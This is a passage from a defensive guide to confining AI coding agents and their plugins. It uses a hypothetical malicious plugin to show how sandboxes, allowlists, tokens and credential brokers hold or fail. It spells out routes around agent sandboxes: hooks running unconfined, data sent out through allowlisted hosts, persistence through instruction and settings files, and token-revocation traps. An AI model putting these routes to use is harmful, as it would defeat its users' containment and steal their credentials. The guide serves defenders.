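| Isolation on by default | No | Yes | No | Yes, the agent always runs in a microVM |
| Where commands can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | A separate workspace | The microVM, plus the project folder if the user shares it |
| Network access for commands | Each new host needs approval | Off | Off | An allowlist with some broad entries |
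| Plugin code that starts without the agent | Hooks and local MCP servers run outside | MCP servers have separate controls; hooks wait until the user trusts them | Plugins run in the main program, outside | Inside, except local servers registered through Docker's gateway |

For Claude Code and OpenClaw, the second and third rows apply once the user has turned the sandbox on.

Codex has the safest defaults of the three runtimes. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex confines commands automatically in its default permissions mode. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders stay read-only even in a writable project. On a Mac, Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen policy, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. The same page states that Codex's permission profiles don't cover MCP servers, so report-maker's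 template server would need its own boundary.

Codex also handles hooks differently. It skips a plugin's hook until the user has reviewed and trusted its definition, and it asks again if the definition changes, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*. The consultant would therefore have to review report-maker's hook before it first ran. But the review covers only the definition, not the contents of the file the hook runs, as Datadog Security Labs points out. If the definition only names a script, a thief could rewrite the script without triggering a new review.

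OpenClaw's sandbox runs the agent's tools in a Docker container with no network and gives them a separate workspace instead of the user's own files. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* says that commands there don't inherit the host's environment variables and that OpenClaw refuses to mount common credential folders such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. These protections apply only to tools, and only after the user turns the sandbox on. The Gateway, OpenClaw's main program, stays on the host, and GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) records that plugins run inside OpenClaw's own process as trusted code. OpenClaw uses "plugin" for these in-process extensions. They need the same scrutiny as OpenClaw itself, and confining them means putting the Gateway in a container or virtual machine too.

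Docker Sandboxes is a separate product that runs Claude Code and other agents in a microVM. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes three ways to supply the project:

- no shared folder, so that the agent works on files inside the microVM;
- a direct mount, where the agent edits the user's real files;
- clone mode, where the agent can read the real repository but edits a private copy.

Running it in a project folder mounts that folder directly by default. Clone mode protects the repository from changes, but everything under its top folder remains readable, including `.env` files that git ignores.

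Some connections to the host remain in every mode. Docker by default forwards the SSH agent, a program that holds the user's SSH keys and signs with them on request. A process in the microVM therefore can't copy a key but can use it to log in to other systems. Supported agents can also share a folder of skills across sandboxes. Docker describes that folder as read-only by default in one passage and writable in another, so users should set the access mode themselves. A local MCP server registered through Docker's gateway runs on the host with the host's permissions. If someone put the agent in a microVM to contain report-maker and then registered its template server this way, the server would run outside the microVM.

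### The choices in order

Setting up a boundary involves five decisions. The first is which processes to enclose, which for report-maker means choosing between the whole Claude Code process and each part separately. The table covers the other four decisions for Claude Code's shell sandbox.

| Decision | Default | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Folders to read and write | Reads nearly everything; writes to the project and temporary folders | `denyRead` for the home folder, `allowRead` for the project |
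| Hosts to reach | None until someone approves | `allowedDomains` for the hosts the work needs, `strictAllowlist` to refuse all others |
| If the sandbox can't start | Commands run without it | `failIfUnavailable` set to true |
| If the sandbox blocks a command | The agent may retry it outside | `allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to false |

Blocking the home folder and then reopening the project is safer than listing credential folders one by one, because a list can easily miss some. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives an example of this in the project's settings file, where a dot stands for the project folder. In the user's general settings, the dot stands for `~/.claude`, so the project stays blocked. Tools installed under the home folder may also stop working until the user reopens their folders. The credential folders still need permission rules to block the agent's own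 file tools.

A user can start with an empty list of allowed hosts, work normally for a day and add only those that prove necessary. `strictAllowlist` must be set in the user's own settings, the organisation's managed settings or the command that starts Claude Code, because Claude Code ignores it in a repository's files. In `bypassPermissions` mode, sandboxed commands can contact any host unless `strictAllowlist` or an administrator's equivalent is on.

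The last two decisions determine whether commands can run outside the sandbox. By default, Claude Code keeps working if the sandbox can't start, which is convenient for someone who only wants fewer prompts but dangerous for someone who relies on confinement. The retry option exists because some tools fail in a sandbox for harmless reasons. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve the retry, and in auto mode the classifier decides. But an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, without any prompt. Report-maker's header pre-approves its PDF script, and it is safest to assume that this could have the same effect. Turning retries off avoids this risk.

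The sandbox runtime has its own settings file, `~/.srt-settings.json`. The file must allow writes to the project, Claude Code's configuration and a temporary folder, and network access to Anthropic's servers. The consultant has copied the templates to her own machine, so report-maker needs no other host. Anthropic's guide describes default limits on writing and on the network but none on reading, so she should also use the file to block reads of her credential folders.

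An organisation can use managed settings, including the last two in the table, to impose the shell sandbox on its staff. Developers can still exempt commands through their own settings, because Claude Code has no way to lock the list of exempt commands. Using a container that a team shares through its repository is optional unless the company also prevents people from running Claude Code outside it.

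### Misconfigurations that void the protection

A sandbox can be on in name and confine very little. Anyone checking another person's setup should look for these faults:

| Fault | Why the protection fails | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Linux without bubblewrap or socat, which links the sandbox to its proxy | Commands run unconfined | The `/sandbox` panel shows only a Dependencies tab |
| An exemption for a whole tool or a language such as Python | Matching commands run with full access, including scripts that the agent has just written | A broad pattern under `excludedCommands`; prompts titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)" |
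| File isolation turned off | Commands can change startup files and settings | `filesystem.disabled` set to true |
| Access to Docker's socket | Commands can control the host through Docker | `docker.sock` among the allowed Unix sockets, or all sockets allowed |
| A custom proxy that filters nothing | Claude Code's allowlist no longer applies to that traffic | A proxy port in the sandbox settings; unlisted hosts connect without a prompt |
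| Codex with network access on and no domain rules | Commands can contact any address | `network_access` set to true, with `network_proxy` off |
| OpenClaw in "non-main" mode | The user's main chat runs on the host | `openclaw sandbox explain` reports the mode in effect |

Most sandbox exemptions begin as a fix for a tool that stopped working. For instance, Docker commands don't run inside Claude Code's sandbox, so developers exempt them. Anthropic recommends an exemption pattern that covers only the commands they need. A tool that only lacks access to a folder or host should get that access and stay inside the sandbox.

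The sandbox runtime refuses to start if its settings file is invalid, but if the file is missing, it starts with tight built-in limits. Starting without an error therefore doesn't prove that it loaded the user's settings.

### A harmless test

Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warns that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on a computer however Codex was configured, contrary to OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI has since documented rules that block reading, and a user can test in five minutes whether they work on a particular machine.

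The user writes a small script in the project folder that attempts four actions and prints the result of each:

1. Read a text file containing the word "test" from a folder that the sandbox should block. This should fail.
2. Create an empty file in the home folder, outside the project. This should fail.
3. Open a public web page whose host isn't on the allowlist. This should fail, or produce a prompt that the user refuses.
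4. Create a file in the project folder. This should succeed.

The fourth action shows that the script works, since a broken script would also fail the other three. The actions are in a script because a permission rule might block a direct read before it reached the operating system.

The user then asks the agent to run the script and declines any offer to retry outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that a command typed at Claude Code's shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so running the script there is not a reliable test of the sandbox. In Codex, the `codex sandbox` command can run the script in the sandbox without the agent.

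To test whether the sandbox also confines hooks, the user can register the same script as a temporary hook that runs after file edits. If only Claude Code's shell sandbox is on, all four actions should succeed, because hooks run outside it. If the whole process is sandboxed, the results should match those from when the agent ran the script. In Codex, the test shows whether hooks run under the same limits as commands. Afterwards, the user removes the hook and deletes any files it left.

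The test is worth repeating after a runtime update or settings change, and rerunning the script takes seconds. A pass shows only that the boundary held against these four actions on that day.

### Broken tools and set-up effort

Sandboxes break some ordinary tools, and Anthropic lists several for Claude Code. Most database programs can't connect, because they don't use the proxy. On a Mac, git can't reach a repository over SSH, and GitHub's and Google Cloud's command-line tools may fail to verify secure connections. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy blocks bubblewrap until an administrator adds an exception.

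The user then has to choose between a workaround and an exemption, and every exemption leaves a gap in the sandbox. Another option is to do the awkward step outside the agent's session. The consultant could let the agent prepare changes, then push them to the repository herself from an ordinary terminal, so the sandbox needs neither her SSH key nor access to GitHub.

Sandbox settings need adjusting after the initial setup. OpenAI describes using its internal logs to track how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, and where the settings still need tuning. A person working alone has no such logs but can do much the same by occasionally reviewing the list of allowed hosts. Users are unlikely to keep a confined setup that interrupts them every few minutes, so slightly looser limits that they leave on are better than strict ones they turn off.

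### Allowed hosts that can receive stolen data

An allowlist controls which hosts a program can contact but not whose account receives the data. Developers often allow GitHub, and a sandbox that did so would not have stopped the theft in Mitiga's demonstration. The same problem affects any service where a stranger can open an account, such as file storage or a package registry.

Claude Code's proxy also relies on the hostname the program supplies, and by default it does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic says a hostile program may be able to exploit this to reach a host that isn't on the list. Docker's proxy decrypts web traffic before applying its rules, which gives a stronger check on the destination. A rule based on hosts would still allow an upload to the wrong account on a permitted site.

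Defaults can also be broad. Docker's list includes `*.googleapis.com` for AI services, but the entry covers many other services too, and Docker advises removing entries that the user doesn't need. The University of Cambridge suggests that its staff start Docker sandboxes on the "Balanced" network profile and widen access deliberately.

An empty network allowlist is safest for a plugin that handles confidential files, and report-maker's PDF script can work with one. A plugin that researches topics on the web needs network access, so it shouldn't share a sandbox with files that would cause harm if leaked.

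### Files that take effect later

A confined plugin can still get its code run outside the sandbox if the agent can write to the user's real project folder. The plugin can change the project's build files, editor settings or git hooks, which are scripts that git runs when the user saves or publishes changes. The user then runs them outside the sandbox during ordinary work. Docker advises treating files from a sandbox like those from an untrusted contributor, and notes that changes to git hooks don't appear in git's usual comparison of old and new files.

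Runtimes block the most obvious of these routes, but not all. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime builds its list of protected paths once, at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent creates during the session. The runtime also needs write access to `~/.claude`, and Anthropic tells users to deny writes to the parts that hold configuration. Otherwise a plugin could add a hook that runs unconfined the next time somebody starts Claude Code without the runtime.

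Clone mode, or a copy of the project that exists only in a virtual machine, lets the user review everything at a single point. The consultant could have report-maker work on a copy of the notes, then take out only the finished PDFs.

### Flaws in sandboxes, and skills that need broad access

Sandboxes are software and have flaws of their own, so users should promptly install security updates for the runtime, the container software and the operating system. Using more than one layer also helps, such as running Claude Code's shell sandbox inside a virtual machine. Anthropic says its sandbox reduces risk but isn't a complete isolation boundary, and OpenClaw describes its own in similar terms.

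Some legitimate skills need so much access that confining them prevents little. A skill that deploys software has to connect to the cloud provider and authenticate as the user. If the sandbox contains a key with broad permissions, a malicious update to the skill could use that key through the provider's website, which has to be on the allowlist. File and network limits can't distinguish this misuse from a normal deployment.

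Such a skill is safer in its own environment, separate from other projects and plugins, with either a key that can do only that one job or a credential broker that keeps the real key outside the environment. A user who can't arrange this should run the deployment without the agent, since it usually takes only a few known commands.

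## Keeping credentials out of reach and replacing stolen ones

File and network limits offer little protection when a malicious plugin needs a powerful key to do its job, and they fail if the user forgets to block a folder. The measures below apply to the credentials themselves, so that a malicious plugin finds fewer secrets and the ones it steals stop working sooner.

### Removing secrets from files and variables

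The consultant can start by checking the places where secrets accumulate, such as `~/.aws`, `~/.ssh`, `.env` files and shell history. If she finds a cloud key for a client whose project ended last year, she can revoke it. She can replace the production passwords in a project's `.env` file with ones for a test database. A key she needs once a month can go into a password manager that locks after each use, and she can do the work that needs it outside the agent's session. Whenever she moves a key, she should also replace it, because old copies may remain in backups or in a repository's history.

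Developers often set API keys in a shell startup file, which passes them to every program started from a terminal, including the agent and its plugins. It is safer to set a key only in the terminal window where a job needs it and to start the agent from another window. Anthropic's `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` setting strips credentials from the environment of every program Claude Code starts, with or without the sandbox. Those programs should include report-maker's hook and template server, but either could still read the startup file, so the key has to be removed from that file too.

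Secrets also end up in the conversation. NVIDIA's *GitHub sandbox*, a tutorial on running Claude Code behind a restrictive proxy, has the user paste a GitHub token into the chat. The token is then in the model's context window and normally in the saved transcript, where a plugin can look for it.

### A separate account or machine

Some keys have to stay on the laptop because the consultant uses them every day. She can create a second account there for the agent, with no keys or logins from her main one. The operating system then stops report-maker from opening private files in her main account. This covers the script, the hook and the server, since all three run under the second account. The separation fails if the agent's account has administrator rights or if the main account's files are open to everyone on the machine, so she should check both. OpenClaw's *GitHub identity* recommends a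 dedicated user, a dedicated host or OpenClaw's own sandbox for people who need isolation from hostile code.

Running the agent on a separate computer or virtual machine is stronger still, but convenience features can expose the developer's credentials there. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026) warns about tools that forward logins automatically, such as git credential helpers (programs that supply git with saved passwords) and SSH agent forwarding. When a developer connects to the agent's machine from a code editor, the editor may give that machine a login with full access for as long as the window stays open. During that time, a limited token on the machine gives no protection. To test for this, the consultant can connect as usual and try to copy a private repository that the agent's own token shouldn't open.

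### Short-lived tokens limited to one task

A stolen token does less harm if it opens little and expires soon. GitHub publishes the lifetimes of the credentials it accepts, and they differ widely:

| Credential | What it opens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | Every repository the user can reach | Until somebody cancels it, unless the user sets an expiry date |
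| Fine-grained personal access token | The repositories and permissions the user chooses | Up to a year, or without limit |
| OAuth app token, which a tool can obtain when the user logs in | What the user approved for that tool | Until somebody cancels it |
| GitHub App user token | Repositories that both the user and the app can reach | Eight hours, with a refresh token that lasts six months |
| GitHub App installation token | Chosen repositories and permissions | One hour |
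| User's SSH key | Every repository the user can reach through git | Until somebody deletes it |
| Deploy key, an SSH key for a single project | One repository | Until somebody deletes it |

GitHub cancels personal tokens, OAuth tokens and SSH keys that go unused for a year, but a thief can prevent this by using them. Storing the eight-hour token beside its refresh token makes it less safe, because a thief who copies both may be able to renew the access for months.

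For her own repositories, the consultant can create a fine-grained token that reads one repository and expires in a few days. This is harder for her clients' repositories because a consultant is often an outside collaborator, someone with access to a repository who doesn't belong to the organisation that owns it. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* lists contributing to such repositories among the things fine-grained tokens can't yet do. A classic token would work but would also give access to everything else she can reach. She could instead ask the client's administrator to add a deploy key for the one repository.

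One-hour tokens take more setting up. Someone has to create a GitHub App, install it on the repositories and keep its private key. A program then uses that key to request a token for named repositories and permissions. According to GitHub, if the request names no repositories, the token covers every repository the installation can reach, and if it names no permissions, the token gets all of the app's permissions. The private key must stay outside the agent's account, because a plugin that copied it could request tokens for itself.

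Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but if report-maker is still installed, its hook can copy each new token as it arrives.

### Masking

Masking gives a program a placeholder instead of the secret. In Claude Code, the user lists the credential in the sandbox's settings together with the hosts that may receive it, and the process runs as follows:

1. Claude Code creates a placeholder for the session and shows it to sandboxed commands in place of the key.
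2. A command puts the placeholder into a web request, as it would the real key.
3. The sandbox's proxy swaps in the real key if the request is going to a listed host.

A script that prints its environment variables after an error, the fault that Chen and colleagues found most often, would print only the placeholder.

The proxy can find the placeholder only if an experimental setting lets it decrypt the traffic. If that setting is off, the server rejects the request but the secret doesn't leak. Other mistakes do expose the secret. If the user lists no hosts for a masked key, the proxy sends the real value to every host on the sandbox's allowlist. When the user masks only part of a file on Linux, Claude Code uses a search pattern to find the secret, and if the pattern matches nothing, commands can read the real file by default. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks masked files altogether, so tools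 that log in with them stop working, but masked environment variables still work.

Report-maker's hook and server run outside the sandbox and would still have access to the real key. In a bundle like this, masking therefore protects better against a careless script than against a malicious author.

### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that holds the real secret and uses it on the agent's behalf. Claude Code's masking proxy is a small broker on the user's own machine. Claude Code's cloud sessions use a larger one for GitHub, which Anthropic describes in *Claude Code on the web* and *Cloud environments*:

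1. The user connects a GitHub account, and Anthropic keeps the credential encrypted on its own servers.
2. Each session starts in a new virtual machine with a copy of the repository. Git on that machine has a scoped credential, made for the proxy.
3. When the agent or a plugin fetches or pushes code, git sends the request to the proxy with the scoped credential.
4. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the request against its rules. It rejects attempts to delete a branch (a separate line of work in a repository) and API requests for repositories that aren't attached to the session.
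5. If the request passes, the proxy replaces the scoped credential with the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

A plugin that copied every file and variable on the virtual machine would therefore get the scoped credential but not the GitHub token. The scoped credential works only with the proxy and is subject to its rules.

Anthropic now offers the same arrangement for other services under the name "network secrets". The user stores a key and lists the hosts that may receive it, and a proxy adds the key to requests after they leave the virtual machine. The key applies to every session in that cloud environment, whoever started it. However, any command in the session can read ordinary environment variables in the same settings.

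People who run agents on their own computers can use a broker too. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* explains how Docker Sandboxes keeps a credential on the host and adds it to matching requests from the microVM. Anthropic's *Secure deployment* recommends this kind of proxy generally. Besides hiding the key, the proxy can restrict the agent to approved addresses and log each request where the agent can't alter the log.

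A broker also concentrates risk, because its operator holds the credentials of many users. Someone who uses Anthropic's cloud sessions has to trust Anthropic with a GitHub login. Organisations that route sessions to their own servers supply the git credentials themselves.

### Theft and misuse

An attacker who steals a copy of a secret can use it from any machine until it expires or its owner cancels it. A plugin can also misuse access from where it runs, without ever holding the secret. A broker prevents the theft but not all misuse, because it carries out any request its rules permit, including a malicious plugin's.

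As of early December 2026, Anthropic's GitHub proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update, so a plugin in a cloud session could add harmful code to a project's main branch if the user's account is allowed to push there. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation page *Configure cloud environments* described a limit to the session's current branch, so anyone relying on it would overestimate their protection. Anthropic now tells users to set the limit on GitHub with branch protection rules.

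Reading is harder to restrict because the agent usually needs to read the project. A plugin can send what it reads to any address the session may contact. A broker for GitHub doesn't cover the other addresses, so restricting them requires egress control.

In NVIDIA's tutorial, the proxy lets the agent read from GitHub but by default blocks all writes, so the tutorial's push fails before it reaches GitHub. This prevents a kind of misuse that Anthropic's proxy allows, but the token is in the chat, where it can be stolen. A broker that holds the token and also refuses writes would prevent both the misuse and the theft.

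### What each arrangement would cost the consultant

Suppose the consultant keeps notes for her twelve clients in separate private GitHub repositories. Report-maker turns malicious while she is working for one client, and she finds out three weeks later.

| | Long-lived token for all repositories | One-hour token for one repository | Broker that can only read one repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can copy | The token | The token | Nothing that GitHub accepts |
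| Repositories exposed | Twelve | One | One |
| Changes the attacker can make | Any that the token's permissions allow | Any that the token's permissions allow | None |
| Where the access works | Any machine | Any machine | Only through the broker |
| How long it lasts | Three weeks, until she cancels the token | At most an hour for each token copied | While the plugin runs |
| Work for her afterwards | Cancel the token, check twelve repositories, tell twelve clients | Check one repository, tell one client | Tell one client that somebody may have read the notes |

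The attacker can read the current client's notes in every column, because the agent needs them to write the report. The columns differ in the damage to the other eleven clients and in the attacker's ability to alter files. Moving from the first column to the second provides most of the benefit, and a fine-grained token or deploy key provides much of it without a GitHub App. The broker's main advantage over the one-hour token is that no credential leaves the machine, however often the plugin runs.

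### What to do after a suspected theft

An alert from a decoy key, a strange cloud bill or news that a plugin was malicious is enough reason to start responding to a possible theft. Taking the steps in the wrong order can destroy evidence or give the attacker the new keys.

1. Disconnect the machine from every network, but leave it switched on. The plugin can then send nothing more, and the programs still running remain available for examination.
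2. Keep the evidence. Copy the plugin's folder, the agent's settings, its session transcripts and any activity logs to an external drive, without running any of them. The installation date and the logs show how long the keys were exposed.
3. Cancel the old credentials and issue new ones from a clean machine. An infected machine could leak the replacements.
4. Remove the plugin from the runtime, from folders shared between agents and from any online account that syncs it. Otherwise, the next sync may bring it back.
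5. Inspect the files that the plugin could have changed.
6. Rebuild the machine if any doubt remains.

In the third step, the consultant should start with the accounts that can reset or affect others, such as her email, her password manager and any token that publishes software. Cloud and GitHub credentials come next, then everything else the plugin could have read. Creating a new key usually leaves the old one working, so she has to cancel each old key. She should also log out of all active sessions.

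Cancelling one GitHub token may not be enough, because one login approval for a tool can cover many tokens, with each new machine or login adding another. *Miasma worm, Part 2* (Florescu, 2026), a developer's account of an attack on his own repositories, describes a stolen token that still worked after he had rebuilt his machines from scratch. GitHub says that withdrawing the tool's authorisation in the account settings cancels all of its tokens. A victim who is locked out of the account can still revoke most kinds of token, because GitHub accepts revocation requests for them from anyone who has the token's text. The account's list of SSH keys also needs checking, since an attacker may have added one.

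Revoking a stolen credential can cause some malware to delete files. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* recounts an incident with Mini Shai-Hulud, a credential-stealing program that checked every 60 seconds whether the stolen token still worked and deleted the user's home folder if it didn't. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* reports a similar trap in a toolkit that also alters the settings of AI coding tools. For malware of this kind, SANS, a security training organisation, advises responders to isolate the machine, preserve the evidence and remove the monitoring program before replacing credentials.

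That puts removal before revocation, the reverse of the list above. The order matters less if the machine stays offline, because the watching program can't detect that the token has stopped working. Someone who can find and stop such a program should do that first, since it takes little time. Someone who can't should cancel the keys from another machine and keep the infected one offline until they have erased it. Waiting for an expert while the keys still work is the worst choice, because a thief can use them from elsewhere.

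### Changes that outlast the plugin

Deleting report-maker stops its three programs, but it doesn't revoke a copied key or undo changes to other files. If its hook had added a permission rule that allows every Python command, the rule would remain after the consultant uninstalled the bundle, and the next plugin's Python scripts would run without a prompt.

The files that Anthropic's sandbox protects from changes are also worth inspecting after a theft. The table adds standing instruction files and the operating system's startup programs.

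| Place | What a leftover change could do |
|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and the agent's memory files | Instruct the agent in every session |
| Settings files in `.claude`, in each project and in the home folder | Keep a hook, or a permission rule that removes a prompt |
| `.mcp.json` and `~/.claude.json` | Start an MCP server with each session |
| Folders for skills, agents and commands, and Claude Code's workflow and scheduled-task files | Give the agent new instructions, or run jobs without a request |
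| Shell startup files, `.gitconfig`, git hooks, `.vscode` and `.idea` | Run code when the user opens a terminal, uses git or opens the project |
| The operating system's startup programs, such as LaunchAgents on a Mac | Run code at login, without the agent |

The consultant should read these files in a plain text editor, because starting the agent or opening the project in a code editor could run the change she is looking for. Comparing them with a backup or git copy from before the installation is quicker than reading them through, since few people remember every line of a shell startup file. She should also check each project where the plugin was active and any repository she has published since the installation, because colleagues who copied it may have received the change.

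Rebuilding means erasing the disk, reinstalling the operating system and restoring only documents, because restoring the old settings folders would bring back any changes made to them. It is the right choice if an unknown program ran, if the plugin had administrator rights, or if there are no records of what it did. Florescu's case also shows that a rebuild can't replace the third step, because erasing the disk doesn't stop a token from working on another computer.

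### Why removal from a registry doesn't reach installed copies

When a registry takes down a malicious skill, new users can't install it from there, but existing users still have it. Installing a skill copies a folder, and the skill format doesn't connect that copy to the registry afterward. A browser maker can disable a malicious extension on every machine that has it, but Agent Skills has no equivalent, so users have to find out some other way and delete the folder themselves.

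Chen and colleagues' study comes closest to measuring how long withdrawn material survives. After skill authors deleted secrets from their repositories, more than 50 forks (separate copies of a repository that other people keep) still contained them. In another case, maintainers banned the publisher of a malicious trading skill, searched for the skill's name and found four more forks, but the code kept spreading. The researchers traced one malicious payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names. These figures cover only public repositories. Copies on people's own machines are harder to count, and outsiders can't remove them.

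Version pinning makes this problem worse if the review missed something, because it preserves the malicious version.

A revocation channel could close the gap. Registries would publish a signed list of the hashes of withdrawn skills, and the runtime would check each skill against it before loading. An attacker could evade the check by changing one character, and the 15 names suggest some would, so the list would work best against copies already installed. Whoever maintains the list could also disable other people's tools.

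An organisation can do some of this now by keeping an inventory of the skills on its machines and their hashes. It can then find and delete a withdrawn skill everywhere within hours. The consultant has only a handful of plugins, so she can record each one's publisher, source and installation date, and search for news of them during her monthly review of updates.
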